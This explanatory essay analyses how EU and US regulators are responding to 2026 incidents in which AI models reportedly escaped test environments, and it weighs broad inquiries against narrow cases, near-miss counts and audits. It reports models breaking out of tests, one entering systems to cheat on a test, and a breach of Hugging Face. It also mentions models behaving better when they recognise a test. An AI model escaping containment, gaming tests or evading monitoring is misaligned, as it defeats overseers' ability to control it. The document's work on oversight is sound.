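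The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. After 15 weeks, the requests have produced replies and further questions, but no public findings.

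That isn't slow by the standards of other regulators. NHTSA took about 28 months to get a recall from Tesla over Autopilot, though it got one from Waymo in under eight weeks.

### Does the AI Act cover testing?

A formal case would have to overcome a legal objection. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the summer incidents happened during tests. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test.

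Officials have offered two answers. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the office won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The first argument suits a narrow case, in which the office would have to prove a particular escape and a particular effect in the EU. That looks possible for OpenAI, because the Hugging Face breach affected customers there. It may be harder for Anthropic, because the Commission was still asking whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

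The second argument would allow a much broader case, because the office could examine how a company assesses risk in all its research. Article 55 gives this argument some support by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. A company could reply that this duty begins only once it has put that model on the market. The exemption would then still cover an unreleased model, even if the company already sold others.

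The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the escape may not count as such testing. The Act defines it as something a company does on purpose to gather data outside a laboratory, and nobody meant these models to get out. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, the company would find it harder to describe the test as happening before release.

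No court has ruled on any of this. A developer that loses could appeal to the EU's courts, which might take years to decide. The Commission could reduce the risk by starting with the Hugging Face breach and leaving the broader argument for a later case.

### How broad the inquiries really are

The table compares the two inquiries with a narrow case that nobody has opened.

| | FTC inquiry | AI Office requests | A narrow case on test breakouts |
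|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the incidents | Possibly opened earlier, but the October demands cover them | Sent weeks after them | The breakouts are the whole subject |
| Who has to answer | OpenAI, Anthropic and, later, others | Several developers of the most advanced models | Every developer whose model escaped |
| Subject | Incidents, safeguards, marketing, privacy | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring | Why the models got out and who noticed |
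| What would end it | A lawsuit, a settlement or closure | A formal case, or acceptable answers | Test environments that hold in agreed tests |
| Public findings by 6 December | None | None | Not applicable |

Narrow and broad inquiries differ in degree. Both agencies have asked about specific incidents, and the AI Office's questions became more specific between August and November. A narrow case about breakouts would also cover some general practices, such as how a company isolates its tests and who watches the alerts.

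Broad inquiries often end in narrow findings. In December 2023 the Commission opened a wide-ranging case against X under the Digital Services Act, covering illegal content, manipulation and transparency. Two years later it fined the company €120 million for three specific violations: the misleading design of its blue checkmark, an inadequate database of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The parts about illegal content and manipulation were still open. The Commission may have found these violations only because its inquiry was broad. But it might have reached the same findings sooner through three narrower cases.

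### The case for starting broad

A narrow case needs a series of failures, so a regulator couldn't bring one after a first catastrophe. NHTSA could wait for a second Waymo car to pass a school bus, but nobody would want to wait for a second AI-assisted epidemic. Virkkunen says the risks are currently mainly in cybersecurity, but has warned that terrorists could get hold of powerful models or that people could use them to develop biological weapons.

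A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000.

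| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |

These figures are only upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. They also assume that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. By the same reasoning, ten years without an AI catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to 26% a year, even if the models had stayed the same.

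The rule of three also limits broad inquiries, because an agency can't measure a one-in-a-million risk with a few thousand tests of the whole system. But it can test the safeguards separately. Suppose a company relies on three safeguards to keep a model inside its test environment, and each fails once in 100 attempts. A few thousand trials would show those failure rates. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail together once in a million attempts.

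They may not be independent. Suppose that once in every 1,000 failures of the first safeguard, the cause also disables the other two, perhaps because one engineer configured all three with the same password. The rate of complete failure is then

0.01 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 91,000, which is 11 times as high. In 10,000 trials, an agency would expect about 100 failures of the first safeguard and probably no complete breakout, whether or not there is a shared cause. It would have to look at how the company built and ran the safeguards.

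Shared causes often lie in how an organisation works. In 1986, hot gas leaking past a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and NASA redesigned the joint. In 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its return after a piece of foam damaged its wing. The physical faults were different, but investigators of the second accident found that NASA's culture had contributed as much as the foam, and that managers had grown used to damage that engineers never intended to allow, as they had before *Challenger*.

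The shuttle accidents only partly support broad inquiries, because such an inquiry can identify the right cause and still not get it fixed. The commission that investigated *Challenger* had also examined NASA's management and recommended changes to it. NASA created a new safety office, but the second investigation found that the reforms hadn't lasted.

The last argument for starting broad is that narrow cases may take too long. NHTSA's preliminary evaluations took 617 days on average in the auditors' main sample. If a developer released a new flagship model every four months, an AI agency working at that pace would finish a case five models after opening it. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts who advise the Commission on the AI Act have told Virkkunen that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, and that many incidents may go unreported. If they are right,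 each narrow case could deal with a model that the developer has already replaced with a riskier one.

But a broad inquiry keeps up with new models better only if it examines practices that carry over from one model to the next, such as who can delay a release. Otherwise, covering more just makes the inquiry take longer, and the company's answers about its safeguards go out of date too.

### Near misses as early evidence

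Supporters of narrow cases reply that an agency doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe if it counts near misses. The summer incidents support this reply, because an agency could count the breakouts, none of which had caused a known catastrophe.

Near misses are most useful when the serious harm would follow the same path as the minor one. A model that enters a company's systems to cheat on a test could enter a hospital's systems in much the same way. Near misses for a biological attack are harder to identify. An agency could count conversations in which a user got past a chatbot's safeguards and received dangerous advice, but most of those users would be curious, joking or testing the chatbot. The agency might learn little from thousands of such conversations about the one person who has a laboratory and intends to use it.

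People who want reassurance can also misread a count. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had found damaged seals after several flights. Because each flight landed safely, NASA wrongly concluded from these near misses that the shuttle could tolerate the damage.

The Commission is asking whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, the count of reported near misses may become less reliable just as the danger grows. A fall in the count could then mean only that developers had missed more of them.

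The near-miss reply works well for breakouts, partly because logs can record them and outsiders sometimes notice them. It works less well for harms that depend on a rare user or on several safeguards failing together. Those harms are a better reason for a broad inquiry than the general fear that AI is dangerous.

### Too many documents

A small agency may also get more documents than it can read. Suppose a 50-page demand to one company brings in a million documents. A reviewer who reads 50 an hour would need 20,000 hours, or about 12 working years. All 36 people in the AI Office's enforcement unit would need about four months if they did nothing else.

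AI tools can reduce this burden considerably. If software picks out 20,000 documents as probably relevant, one person can read them in about ten weeks. The agency would then have to check for relevant documents the software missed. If staff read a random sample of 3,000 rejected documents and find nothing relevant, then by the rule of three, up to about one in 1,000 of the rest could still matter. That would be 980 documents, and the important one could be among them.

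Narrow cases can also be large. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its Autopilot investigation, but investigators could ask the same few questions about each one. A broad demand brings in contracts, chat messages, test results and board papers, which raise different questions.

Earlier broad inquiries have been slow to produce public results. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about the security of users' data and false statements that ChatGPT made about people. By the end of 2025 the agency had announced no result. In December 2020 it ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they used personal data, and it published its report almost four years later. This was a study, not an enforcement case, and the report gave the public a detailed account of the industry. A four-year wait would be a much bigger problem for AI, because most of the models described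 would be obsolete.

### Fishing expeditions

Companies often complain that a broad demand is a *fishing expedition*, meaning that the government suspects nothing in particular and hopes to find something. The Supreme Court used that phrase in 1924 when it refused to let the FTC search through tobacco companies' correspondence. The Court later became far more permissive, and under *Morton Salt* an agency may investigate just because it wants assurance that a company is obeying the law.

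The complaint is therefore a weak legal defence, but it identifies a real problem. An agency that asks about incidents, marketing and privacy at once will probably find some violation at any large company. It may then bring the case it can prove instead of the one that matters. For example, an investigation into how models escape could end in a settlement over a badly worded privacy policy.

Broad inquiries sometimes uncover violations, as when closer supervision exposed Fiat Chrysler's missing death and injury reports. But NHTSA already had reason to look, because the company had mishandled recalls. The breakouts gave the AI Office a comparable reason to ask about test environments and monitoring, but they gave the FTC much less reason to ask about privacy, unless it had other evidence.

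An agency can reduce the risk by writing down which questions it wants to answer, and what would make it stop, before it sends a broad demand. The AI Office's November questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies made would be a reasonable start. The agency could also ask how long each company took to notice an escape. A company can answer these questions in a few pages, and investigators can ask for the underlying records where an answer looks doubtful.

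### Rules for companies, and audits

A legislature can make broad oversight routine, so that an agency doesn't have to justify each new inquiry. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than particular models or uses. A rule might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. The company would have duties covering security, testing and risk management across all its models.

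A rule requiring companies to isolate dangerous tests could largely avoid the dispute over the AI Act's research exemption. It would apply before release, because the duty would fall on the company rather than on a product on the market. It would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which customers never see and can't complain about.

A rule for the largest developers has the same weakness as New York's reporting law, because spending is only a rough guide to danger. A small company could strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and stay well below the spending threshold. An agency could bring a narrow case against that company once its product causes harm. Such a rule would also provide little information about how common any failure is, so the agency would still need tests and usage figures.

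In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations and researchers point out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removing models from the market.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits will start in 2028, about a year and a half after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

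Audits can find what a narrow case would miss, such as a safeguard that exists only on paper or a safety team that nobody consults. They don't need a complaint or an injured user to begin. But if a developer releases three flagship models a year, two may already be out of date when the annual audit starts.

The bigger problem is that auditors may depend on the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. The researchers worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some plants at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, so the auditor's independence probably matters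 even more.

Even honest supervisors may not act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the US Federal Reserve's review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time. An audit law therefore needs deadlines for repairs and penalties for missing them.

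| Approach | What starts it | What it can catch that a narrow case may miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad inquiry | An agency's decision | Weak safeguards that have not yet caused harm | It may have no clear end |
| Company-level rules | A company's size or spending | Risks from unreleased and internal models | Small companies with dangerous models |
| Annual audits | The calendar | Safeguards that staff ignore or bypass | Auditors may depend on the company or arrive too late |

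Audits could also make near-miss counts more useful. An auditor could stage 50 harmless breakouts in a company's test environment, without warning the staff who monitor it, and see how many they catch. Suppose they catch 45 and the company has logged 180 real near misses that year. If its monitoring catches real events as often as staged ones, the true number is about 200, or between roughly 190 and 230 allowing for the small number of staged events. On the same assumption, a rival that caught 10 of the 50 staged breakouts and logged only 60 near misses would have had about 300, although its raw count would make it look three times as safe as the first company.
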